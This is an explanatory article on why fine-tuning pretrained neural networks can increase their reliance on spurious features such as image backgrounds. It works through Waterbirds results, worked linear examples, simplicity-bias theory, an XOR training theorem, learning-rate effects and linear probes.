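# Why fine-tuning a pretrained model can increase its reliance on spurious features, and what theory says about it

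## What is a spurious feature, and what would it mean for fine-tuning to amplify it?

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, general dataset (pretraining) and training it further on a smaller one for a particular task. A network pretrained on everyday photographs already turns an image into useful measurements of edges, textures and shapes, so a hospital or a bird survey can get a good classifier by fine-tuning it on a few thousand of its own labelled pictures.

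In such a network, every layer but the last helps turn the input into a list of numbers, its features. The last layer, called the output layer or head, takes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a prediction. Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Linear probing keeps the features frozen and trains only a new output layer. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable correction, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and $r = 8$, that leaves 16,000 numbers to train instead of a million. LoRA can change the features, but only through corrections of rank at most $r$.

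The fine-tuning data may contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For example, if most of a hospital's pneumonia X-rays come from one scanner, the text that scanner stamps in the corner predicts pneumonia. The pretrained network may already use such accidental cues. How fine-tuning treats them is only partly understood. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) still lists, as one of the basic questions for theory, when fine-tuning can use what a pretrained model encodes without also learning spurious features.

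### Core features, spurious features and groups

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in a forest. The bird is the core feature because it predicts the label in the training data and wherever anyone will use the model. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in this dataset but not in general.

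There are several ways to make this precise, and they don't quite agree. For Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, a feature $\phi(x)$ is core if the distribution of the label given $\phi(x)$ is the same in training and at test time, and spurious otherwise. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) sets a stricter condition. Given the core feature, the spurious one must carry extra information about the label during training and none in deployment:

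$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

Taken literally, this definition excludes Waterbirds, because the bird alone determines the label and the background adds no information. The looser definition covers Waterbirds as well as cases where the core feature is itself unreliable. The distinction matters because models go wrong for quite different reasons in these two kinds of cases.

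Reliance on a feature is the amount by which a model's output changes when an experimenter changes that feature and holds everything else fixed: the same gull with a forest behind it. Few studies measure this directly. Most report accuracy by group, where a group is one combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four. Of its 4,795 training images only 56 show a waterbird on land, and this group, together with landbirds on water, makes up the minority groups, in which the background points to the wrong label. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model $f$ handles worst. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, write it as

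$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \ \text{Acc}(f, \mathcal{D}_g^{\text{te}}),$$

with $\mathcal{D}_g^{\text{te}}$ the test examples of group $g$.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, and reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst group. The 97.3% is an in-distribution (ID) figure, meaning accuracy on data drawn like the fine-tuning data. Because the test set splits the backgrounds evenly, the researchers calculated this figure by weighting the groups by their training proportions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently, for instance with many more waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest OOD accuracy that any mix of the same groups could produce.

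### Four outcomes

If a pretrained network already relies on a spurious cue, fine-tuning can leave that reliance about the same, weaken it or strengthen it. Fine-tuning can also make the model rely on a new cue that didn't affect the pretrained network's output. People tend to call all of these outcomes "bias", but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

Fine-tuned networks do inherit biases from pretraining, but less regularly than one might expect. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one network to classify the gender of celebrities' faces and three control networks to recognise other attributes, such as hats. They then fully fine-tuned each on 1,024 images to detect one of 11 further attributes. For only four of the 11, including earrings and bags under the eyes, the gender-pretrained network had a bigger gap in false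 positives between women and men than any of the controls. With enough fine-tuning data, the difference between the gender-pretrained network and the controls disappeared.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026), a small study of chest X-rays, comes closest to showing a cue that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. It found an attention head (a component that weights some parts of the image above others) that concentrated on text stamped in the corner of the picture in 61.5% of 200 X-rays before full fine-tuning and 62.5% after, a difference of two images. The average ratio of attention on the corner to attention on the lungs fell from 35.6 to 29.2. These results show at most that the head kept its focus on the corner, though the paper suggests that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut. When the researchers switched the head off in a classifier that others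 had fine-tuned on X-rays, the prediction changed for 4.9% of the images with the corner fixation and 5.2% of those without it, so there is no sign here that the diagnosis depended on the head.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains some odd effects in language models as reliance on new cues. According to the paper, gradient updates cannot separate what made the task learnable from what merely accompanied it in the data, so fine-tuning builds reliance on both.

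### Amplified compared with what?

Fine-tuning amplifies a spurious feature if the model relies on that feature more after fine-tuning, relative to a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether fine-tuning counts as amplifying the feature.

The pretrained model often can't serve directly as the baseline for measuring amplification, because it has no output for the new task. A network pretrained on general photographs, for example, has no "waterbird" score to compare with. Researchers can instead train a linear output layer on the frozen pretrained features, called a linear probe, and compare the fully fine-tuned network with that. This comparison isolates the effect of changing the features. It doesn't show how much the model relied on the background before any training on the new task, because the probe's output layer has learned from the same skewed data and may also weight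 the background heavily.

Comparing the fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch on the same data instead shows whether pretraining made things better or worse. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two networks usually differ in other ways too. In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, the network trained from scratch was fairer than the pretrained networks, but also less accurate, until the fine-tuning set grew to its full size of about 130,000 images.

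The last candidate is the correlation in the data. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, introduced a measure of this kind to fix flaws in an earlier one, and Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used it in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. It takes the rate at which the model predicts a class within a group, subtracts the rate at which that class occurs there, and averages over classes and groups, with signs set so that exaggerating the existing correlation counts as positive. A score of zero means that the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased. Hall and colleagues inverted the images in one group and trained image classifiers, without fine-tuning, at many strengths of correlation between inversion and label. On a dataset of clothing pictures, amplification appeared at intermediate strengths and vanished when the correlation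 was perfect. It had to vanish there because the labels already matched the cue in every case, so the predictions couldn't match it more often. A model that relies entirely on a spurious feature can therefore show no amplification by this measure.

Any baseline needs the same training recipe as the model it is compared with. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned the same architecture on a close copy of Waterbirds and got 73.8% accuracy on the worst group, against the 60.0% reported three years earlier. Comparing results across those two papers would show a 14-point difference that couldn't be attributed to any particular cause.

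### Why a fall in OOD accuracy is not enough

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) states that high worst-group accuracy indicates less reliance on the spurious attribute, and most of the field interprets it this way. Results from Kirichenko and colleagues support this as a rule of thumb. They varied only how often bird and background matched in training, and worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% at a 50% match rate to 73.8% at 95% and 38.4% at 100%.

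In the same experiment, one model was fine-tuned only on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned from that data to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey test images but 75.2% on ordinary Waterbirds images, about the same as for the model trained with the 95% correlation. The unfamiliar scenery may have disturbed its features, or the model may have kept some use of backgrounds from pretraining. Either way, a worst-group score in the mid-seventies does not show that a model learned the spurious cue from its fine-tuning data.

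The minority images may also simply be harder to classify. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested shifts in the mix of species within the minority group, and most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. That loss could occur without any change in how the models use backgrounds. Full fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy without any accidental cue, through feature distortion, in which the pretrained features change along directions present in the fine-tuning data but not along others.

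Changing the cue and checking whether the output changes gives better evidence. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey at test time, the worst-group accuracy of the 95% model rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds had been affecting its answers. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a quick screen before any such editing. It takes examples that contain a surface cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue usually goes with, and checks whether the model predicts that usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Only cues that pass this screen are then tested with altered texts.

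Even a good intervention needs a baseline to show whether fine-tuning increased a model's reliance on spurious features. *FiLoRA* (2026) removed spurious features from inputs and counted how many predictions stayed the same. Models adapted by full fine-tuning and by ordinary LoRA were both unstable, which is evidence that they relied on those features. But models steered by prompt alone were also unstable, so we should not attribute the instability to fine-tuning.

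### When the best fit is the spurious one

A linear model is enough to show one reason why training would favour a spurious cue in the first place. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a core cue $c$ agrees with it 90% of the time, and a spurious cue $s$ agrees with it 95% of the time. Both cues take the values $\pm 1$, and their errors are independent given the label. The model is $\hat{y} = w_c c + w_s s$, and training minimises the average squared error.

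The solution depends only on averages of products. Agreement of 90% gives $E[cy] = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and likewise $E[sy] = 0.9$. Independence given the label makes $E[cs] = 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero yields

$$w_c + 0.72\,w_s = 0.8, \qquad 0.72\,w_c + w_s = 0.9,$$

and so $w_c \approx 0.32$ and $w_s \approx 0.67$. Because the second weight is larger, the sign of the prediction is always the sign of $s$. The core cue changes how far the output lies from zero and never changes the decision.

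In training, the classifier is right 95% of the time, but it is always wrong in the minority groups, where $s$ points the wrong way. If $s$ becomes random after deployment, its accuracy drops to 50%, while a classifier that used only the core cue would stay at 90%. More data would not help, since these are the weights for unlimited data. The squared error is not the cause either. The exact log-odds of the label are $c \ln 9 + s \ln 19$, or about $2.2c + 2.9s$, which always has the same sign as $s$, so the most accurate classifier on this training distribution also follows $s$.

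The example also shows that whether fine-tuning amplifies $s$ depends on the baseline. Suppose pretraining is the same least-squares fit on data where $s$ agrees with the label at a different rate, and fine-tuning runs to the minimum on the 90%/95% data.

| Agreement of $s$ with the label in pretraining | $w_s$ before | $w_s$ after | Outcome | Accuracy with $s$ random, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
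| 50% | 0 | 0.67 | acquired | 90%, 50% |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.67 | strengthened | 90%, 50% |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.67 | kept | 50%, 50% |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.67 | weakened | 50%, 50% |

All four rows end at the same model because this problem has a single minimum and every start leads there. There is therefore no amplification relative to a model trained from scratch. All four rows do show amplification relative to the data, since the predictions always agree with $s$ while the labels agree with it only 95% of the time. In the last row, reliance falls by about a quarter and OOD accuracy doesn't change.

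Ye and colleagues prove a general version for continuous cues. In their model the label equals a core signal plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and in training the spurious feature equals the label plus noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The training loss is lowest when the core feature gets the share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

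of the weight and the spurious feature gets the rest. If the core noise has twice the variance of the spurious noise, the split is one third to two thirds. This result concerns where the minimum lies and not how training gets there, so it applies to fine-tuning and to training from scratch alike. Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a related linear model, having deliberately set the core noise much higher than the spurious noise.

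In Waterbirds, by contrast, the core feature is nominally perfect. Ye and colleagues put its core noise at 0% and its spurious noise at 5%, and with no core noise the formula gives the background no weight. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as one of the most canonical cases in the literature, with a core feature that is fully informative but harder to learn. A model that used only the bird would make no errors in training or afterwards, but the fine-tuned ResNet-50 got 40% of its worst group wrong. The training optimum cannot explain those errors, so the cause must lie in how networks learn. The usual proposed explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient training to learn simple predictive features before complex ones.

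## Why does gradient descent take up a spurious feature when a better one is available?

Gradient descent changes every weight a little at each step, in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual version, estimates that direction from a small batch of examples. Nothing in this rule inherently favours a background over a bird, so an explanation of the Waterbirds errors has to show how the background gets an advantage during training.

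Simplicity bias as defined above is a fairly weak claim about the order in which networks learn features. The strong claim is that networks learn only the simplest features that solve the task, even when more robust but more complex ones are present. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) calls this extreme simplicity bias. If only the weak claim holds, longer training might fix the problem.

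### Evidence for the strong claim

Testing the strong claim requires a definition of "simple". Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if the feature is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line.

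They trained networks on artificial data with one linear feature and many five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To measure reliance on a feature, they shuffled it across examples so it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features at once had no effect on the predictions, even with 249 banded features and one linear feature. The networks could learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy once the linear feature was gone.

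The same thing happened with images. Each image stacked a handwritten digit on a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these perfectly, and all four ignored the photograph, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In one version of the experiment, the simple linear feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band features predicted it 100% of the time. The networks still relied only on the linear feature and were about 95% accurate on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they must have memorised many of the training examples for which that feature predicted the wrong label, as the ResNet-50 did on Waterbirds.

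Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained from random weights on data with one linear feature and one three-band feature. After a constant number of steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the three-band feature, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and test error is already close to zero.

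Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real data are the simple ones, but these experiments don't establish that. Counting linear pieces doesn't show whether a lake is simpler than a pelican. The two halves also never disagreed in the digit-and-photograph data, so training never penalised a network for ignoring the photograph.

### How a small advantage compounds

A model with two weights per feature is enough to show how one feature gets ahead. This is an illustration, not a theorem about real networks. Let the prediction be

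$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the first-layer weight of feature $i$, $a_i$ is its output weight, and the product $\beta_i = a_i w_i$ is its coefficient. All features have the same variance, and feature $i$ has correlation $r_i$ with the label. Training starts at $w_i = w_0$ and $a_i = 0$, and it minimises half the average squared error in very small steps.

While predictions are small, the error is almost equal to the label itself, so the features don't affect one another. The weights then follow

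$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = r_i w_i, \qquad \frac{dw_i}{dt} = r_i a_i.$$

Each weight grows in proportion to the other. The solution is $a_i = w_0 \sinh(r_i t)$ and $w_i = w_0 \cosh(r_i t)$, which gives

$$\beta_i(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} w_0^2 \sinh(2 r_i t).$$

If the first layer is frozen, $w_i$ stays at $w_0$ and the coefficient grows only in a straight line, as $w_0^2 r_i t$. (The field's names for training with and without substantial change in the features are the rich and lazy regimes.)

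Suppose the spurious feature has twice the correlation of the core feature, and let $w_0 = 0.1$. Consider the time $t$ when $r_i t$ is 1.5 for the spurious feature and 0.75 for the core feature.

| | Spurious coefficient | Core coefficient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers train | 0.050 | 0.011 | 4.7 |
| First layer frozen | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 2 |

With a frozen first layer, the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the core coefficient equals the ratio of the correlations. When both layers train, the ratio starts at 2 and then grows, because the feature that is ahead speeds up more. Smaller starting weights make the ratio larger, since the growth has longer to compound before predictions become large. Starting from $w_0 = 0.01$, the spurious coefficient reaches 0.05 when $r_i t$ is about 3.8, at which point it is about 45 times the core coefficient.

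In this example, unlike in Waterbirds, the spurious feature is the better predictor. But the weight on a less reliable feature can also grow faster, because growth depends on the average of $x_i y$, which reflects both how large the feature is and how often it agrees with the label. If a background cue agrees with the label 95% of the time and takes the values $\pm 1$, its average is 0.9. A core feature that always agrees with the label but takes the values $\pm 0.45$ has an average of 0.45. The ratio is again 2, so the weight on the background cue grows faster.

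The gap eventually disappears if the data determine a unique best set of coefficients, as in the linear model of the previous section, because both ways of training then reach the same solution. Large networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the training data equally well, so the order in which features grow can affect which solution training reaches.

### How the shortcut suppresses the signal

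In the small model, the two features grow side by side. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that in a nonlinear network, one feature's early lead can also hold back the other.

Their inputs are strings of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on the first two:

$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

so it is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function. Neither coordinate is any use alone, because $x_1$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the label. The third coordinate is the spurious cue. It equals the label with probability $1 - \lambda$ and the opposite of the label with probability $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is the share of minority examples. The other $d - 3$ coordinates are noise.

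The network has two layers and $p$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\ w_j \cdot x).$$

Both layers train together from small random weights of scale $\theta$, using SGD with learning rate $\eta$ on the logistic loss (the usual loss for two-class problems). Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise any. LaBonte and Muthukumar split each neuron's incoming weights into three parts: $w_{\text{sp}}$ along the spurious coordinate, $w_{\text{sig}}$ along the direction that helps compute XOR, and the remainder. They then track how each part grows.

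**Sign alignment.** A neuron helps the network follow the cue only if its output weight $a$ has the same sign as $w_{\text{sp}}$. About half of the neurons start with mismatched signs. In these neurons, the gradient pushes $w_{\text{sp}}$ through zero. After about $\sqrt{\log d}/(\eta\sqrt{d})$ steps, a tiny fraction of training, the signs match in every neuron.

**Exponential growth.** From then on each step changes the spurious part by an amount proportional to

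$$\eta\,(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta),$$

which is compound growth, as in the two-weight model. The signal can grow at a compound rate too, but it gets a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$ up to logarithmic terms. Nothing suppresses it yet. After about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps, the network's answer on a typical input is already just the value of $x_3$.

The signal doesn't catch up during the rest of training, which is most of it, because of how the logistic loss weights examples. An example that the network classifies correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Once the spurious part is large, the network classifies nearly every majority example this way, and these examples would otherwise have supplied most of the gradient towards learning XOR. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the network's output on typical inputs, the growth rate of the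 signal falls roughly as $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. The spurious part also slows down, but it keeps growing, so it suppresses the signal more strongly over time.

Theorem 3.2 gives the outcome. With high probability, after $T$ steps,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \le d^{-C},$$

for a suitably large constant $C$. As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, which is far worse than guessing. The number of steps $T$ is of order $\log d/\eta$, or slightly less when the initial weights are larger. An earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow showed that the same kind of network learns XOR from about $d$ examples, times a power of $\log d$, when there is no spurious cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network sees about that many examples or more and still follows the cue.

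The theorem concerns training from scratch. A pretrained network may already have a good detector for the core feature, so the signal wouldn't begin with the $\sqrt{d}$ disadvantage that the proof depends on. But it may also have a strong detector for the spurious feature. The theorem also covers training only up to step $T$, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR eventually.

The theorem also requires the minority share to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the dimension $d$ grows, so it does not cover a constant share, such as 5% at every $d$. Only the suppression phase needs this condition, but the theorem depends on that phase.

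LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence for a constant minority share, but it is more encouraging. As the network grows more confident, its errors on minority examples produce very large losses, and if there are enough of those examples, they eventually outweigh the majority. The spurious part then stops growing and may shrink. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough minority share, several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500, and the network then classified both groups correctly. It kept the spurious feature, but in different neurons from the signal, which could help explain why retraining only the last layer works.

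They also analysed a simplified version with one representative neuron. Suppose the spurious part has settled at the level where majority and minority examples balance. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

If the signal starts at 0.001, it overtakes the spurious part after about 27 units of time (learning rate times steps) with a 5% minority, 84 with 1%, and 570 with 0.1%. In this idealised setting, the strong form of simplicity bias is temporary, but it lasts longer as minority examples become rarer. It is unproved whether a full network behaves this way.

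### When the core feature is just as simple

The experiments with banded features and the XOR theorem both make the core feature harder to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether models use spurious features even without that difficulty. They studied tasks in which a simple linear rule on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature takes only two values, is sometimes wrong, and is independent of the core feature given the label. Linear classifiers often use the spurious feature anyway, and the paper identifies two causes, which it calls geometric skew and statistical skew.

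Geometric skew concerns the classifier that training converges to. When a linear rule can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin classifier. This is the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A rule needs large weights when some examples lie close to its boundary, but also using a spurious feature can let it meet this requirement with smaller weights.

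Suppose that the core feature has strength 1 for clear pictures of birds and 0.1 for blurred ones, always with the correct sign. The background has strength 1 and usually has the correct sign. The training set has many majority examples, a few of them blurred, but so few minority examples that all of them happen to be clear. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 10 to give the blurred pictures a score of 1. A classifier that uses both features needs

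$$0.1\,w_c + w_s \ge 1 \quad \text{(blurred, majority)}, \qquad w_c - w_s \ge 1 \quad \text{(clear, minority)}.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c \approx 1.82$ and $w_s \approx 0.82$, with a combined length of about 2.0 instead of 10, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It classifies every training example correctly, including the whole minority group, but it misclassifies a blurred bird on the wrong background, which gets a score of $0.18 - 0.82 = -0.64$.

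Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $\rho$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority examples from the core feature alone, divided by the size needed to classify all the examples that way. For a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\rho} \ \le\ w_{\text{sp}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

In the bird example, $\rho = 0.1$, so the bounds are 0.37 and 9. They are loose, but they rule out a spurious weight of zero. When the minority is about as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $\rho$ is close to 1, and the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero.

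The theorem therefore requires $\rho$ to be small when the minority group is small. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the researchers found that the required weights do grow with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases, as in the bird example, but they didn't prove it. They also added a background colour to a digit task and reversed its relation to the label at test time. The more often colour and label had agreed in training, the lower the max-margin classifier's test accuracy was.

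Statistical skew concerns how long training takes to reach the max-margin classifier. Without the blurred pictures, the core feature always has strength 1, and the max-margin classifier ignores the background completely, however often the background agrees with the label. Gradient descent still picks up the background because its first steps follow each feature's average correlation with the label, and the background is correlated with the label.

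This case has an exact solution if training uses the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss, and starts from zero weights. With $p$ the share of examples on which the background is right,

$$w_s = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 + 2pt}{1 + 2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1-p)t)\big].$$

For $p = 0.95$ the background weight rises to about 1.47 and stays there. The core weight keeps growing, so reliance on the background falls only in relative terms. The ratio $w_s/w_c$ is 0.62 at $t = 10$ and 0.24 at $t = 1{,}000$. Training a thousand times longer, to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, roughly halves it to 0.11. The paper's second theorem shows that the ratio declines in proportion to $1/\ln t$ on every task of this kind without geometric skew, and that it declines more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. Full convergence would remove the reliance on the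 background here, but nobody trains for long enough to get close.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether statistical skew also affects neural networks by changing the correlation between a spurious cue and the label without changing the geometry of the data. They made two copies of each image in a set, one with a cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. Then they duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the ten-to-one data were still less accurate than networks trained on the balanced data when the cue changed at test time, both for a fully connected network on digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

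Both theorems are about linear classifiers, so they apply directly to linear probing if the frozen features meet the paper's conditions, but they don't cover full fine-tuning. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites them only for models that start from random weights and uses a separate argument for pretrained ones.

Simplicity bias is therefore only one possible explanation for the errors on Waterbirds. The training set has so few waterbirds on land that geometric skew could produce errors on new images of them even if birds were as easy to learn as backgrounds. We can't tell from the Waterbirds scores alone which cause matters more.

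### How much depends on the learning rate

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that the learning rate greatly affects how much a model relies on spurious features, which suggests that simplicity bias is not a fixed property of gradient descent.

The researchers trained several kinds of network on datasets with a known spurious cue and varied only the learning rate, up to the point where training broke down. In most experiments, they kept the rate constant and trained until the network classified every training example correctly, so that networks with low rates also finished training. In one dataset, Colored MNIST, a handwritten digit's colour matches its class in 97.5% of training images but is uninformative at test time. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest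 test accuracy over each range of rates.

| Task | Network | Learning rates | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Digit plus photograph, ten classes | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces), worst group | Pretrained Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9% | 48.2% |

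The proposed mechanism starts from the same early phase as in the XOR theorem, when the network follows the cue and misclassifies the minority examples. Large steps make the weights, and so the outputs, grow quickly, and the network becomes confidently wrong about those examples. Suppose 2.5% of examples contradict the cue. If the network favours the cue's class by log-odds of 1, those examples account for about 10% of the total loss, and if the log-odds rise to 5, they account for 95%. Training then behaves almost as if someone had reweighted the data in favour of the minority. With small steps, the network can instead memorise the minority examples one by one and keep using the cue for the rest.

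Across training runs, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the largest share of the loss that minority examples ever reached. This fits the mechanism but doesn't establish it, and the researchers describe their account as far from a complete explanation. The effect also appears with settings other than the learning rate. When they varied the batch size on Colored MNIST, ResNet18's accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3%, and varying momentum (how far each step carries on in the direction of earlier ones) gave a range of 68.4% to 91.2%. Both settings are known to interact with the effective step size.

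The finding doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, which assumes a learning rate well below $1/\log^3 d$ and fresh examples in every batch. It is harder to reconcile with the seven-band experiment of 2020. Shah and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, and their best networks still used only the 95% feature. This may be because the examples on which their linear feature failed all had values close to zero. A network that relies on such a feature would have low confidence in its predictions on those examples, so they would never dominate the loss. No one appears to have tested this explanation.

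Only the CelebA row of the table involves fine-tuning. The Swin Transformer, an image network, was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The model's worst-group accuracy varied by 7 points, compared with 23 for ResNet18 on Colored MNIST. The two experiments also used different datasets, optimisers and measures of accuracy, so we can't attribute the smaller range to pretraining. Even at the best learning rate, the fine-tuned model misclassified more than half of its worst group.

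## Is the fault in the features or in how the output layer weights them?

A fine-tuned network may rely on the background because its features no longer carry enough information about the bird, or because the output layer gives the background features too much weight. Retraining the output layer would fix the weights but couldn't restore information missing from the features.

Frozen pretrained features are the simplest case, because a linear probe can't change them. Whatever goes wrong happens in the weighting.

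### Why a linear probe gives weight to strong features

Most ways of training a probe keep its weights small, either by penalising the sum of the squared weights (L2 regularisation) or by stopping training early, before the weights have moved far from zero. Both methods favour features that vary a lot between images, because those features can change the output with smaller weights. If a feature has a standard deviation of 5, a weight of 0.2 is enough for a one-standard-deviation change to shift the output by one unit. If the standard deviation is 1, the weight must be 1, and the L2 penalty is 25 times as large.

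In a small example, let the bird feature $c$ always equal the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The background feature is $\gamma b$, where $b$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The number $\gamma$ is how strongly the pretrained network represents the background. If the probe gives the background feature weight $w_b$, the background's effect on the output is $u = \gamma w_b$, and a penalised probe minimises

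$$E\big[(y - w_c c - u b)^2\big] + \tau\left(w_c^2 + \frac{u^2}{\gamma^2}\right).$$

A large $\gamma$ makes the background almost free to use. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$(1+\tau)\,w_c + 0.9\,u = 1, \qquad 0.9\,w_c + \left(1 + \frac{\tau}{\gamma^2}\right)u = 0.9.$$

Early stopping works similarly. The gradient for $w_b$ and the background's effect on the output each contain a factor of $\gamma$, so at the start of training the background's effect grows $0.9\gamma^2$ times as fast as the bird's. The table compares a penalised probe ($\tau = 0.5$) with an unpenalised one that starts from zero and stops at time 1, where time is the learning rate times the number of steps.

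| Training | Background strength $\gamma$ | Effect of bird | Effect of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Penalised | 5 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Stopped early | 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Stopped early | 5 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

With $\gamma = 5$, both probes follow the background whenever it disagrees with the bird, even though the bird feature is perfect. Longer training without a penalty would solve the problem here. The bird's effect overtakes the background's at about time 3.3 and eventually reaches 1, while the background's falls to 0.

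Longer training may not help when there are thousands of features and many ways to fit the data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that the max-margin classifier has the same preference for strong features. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$-th principal component (one of the perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation), and let $v_k$ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. Keeping the weights small, as the max-margin classifier does, then means minimising

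$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

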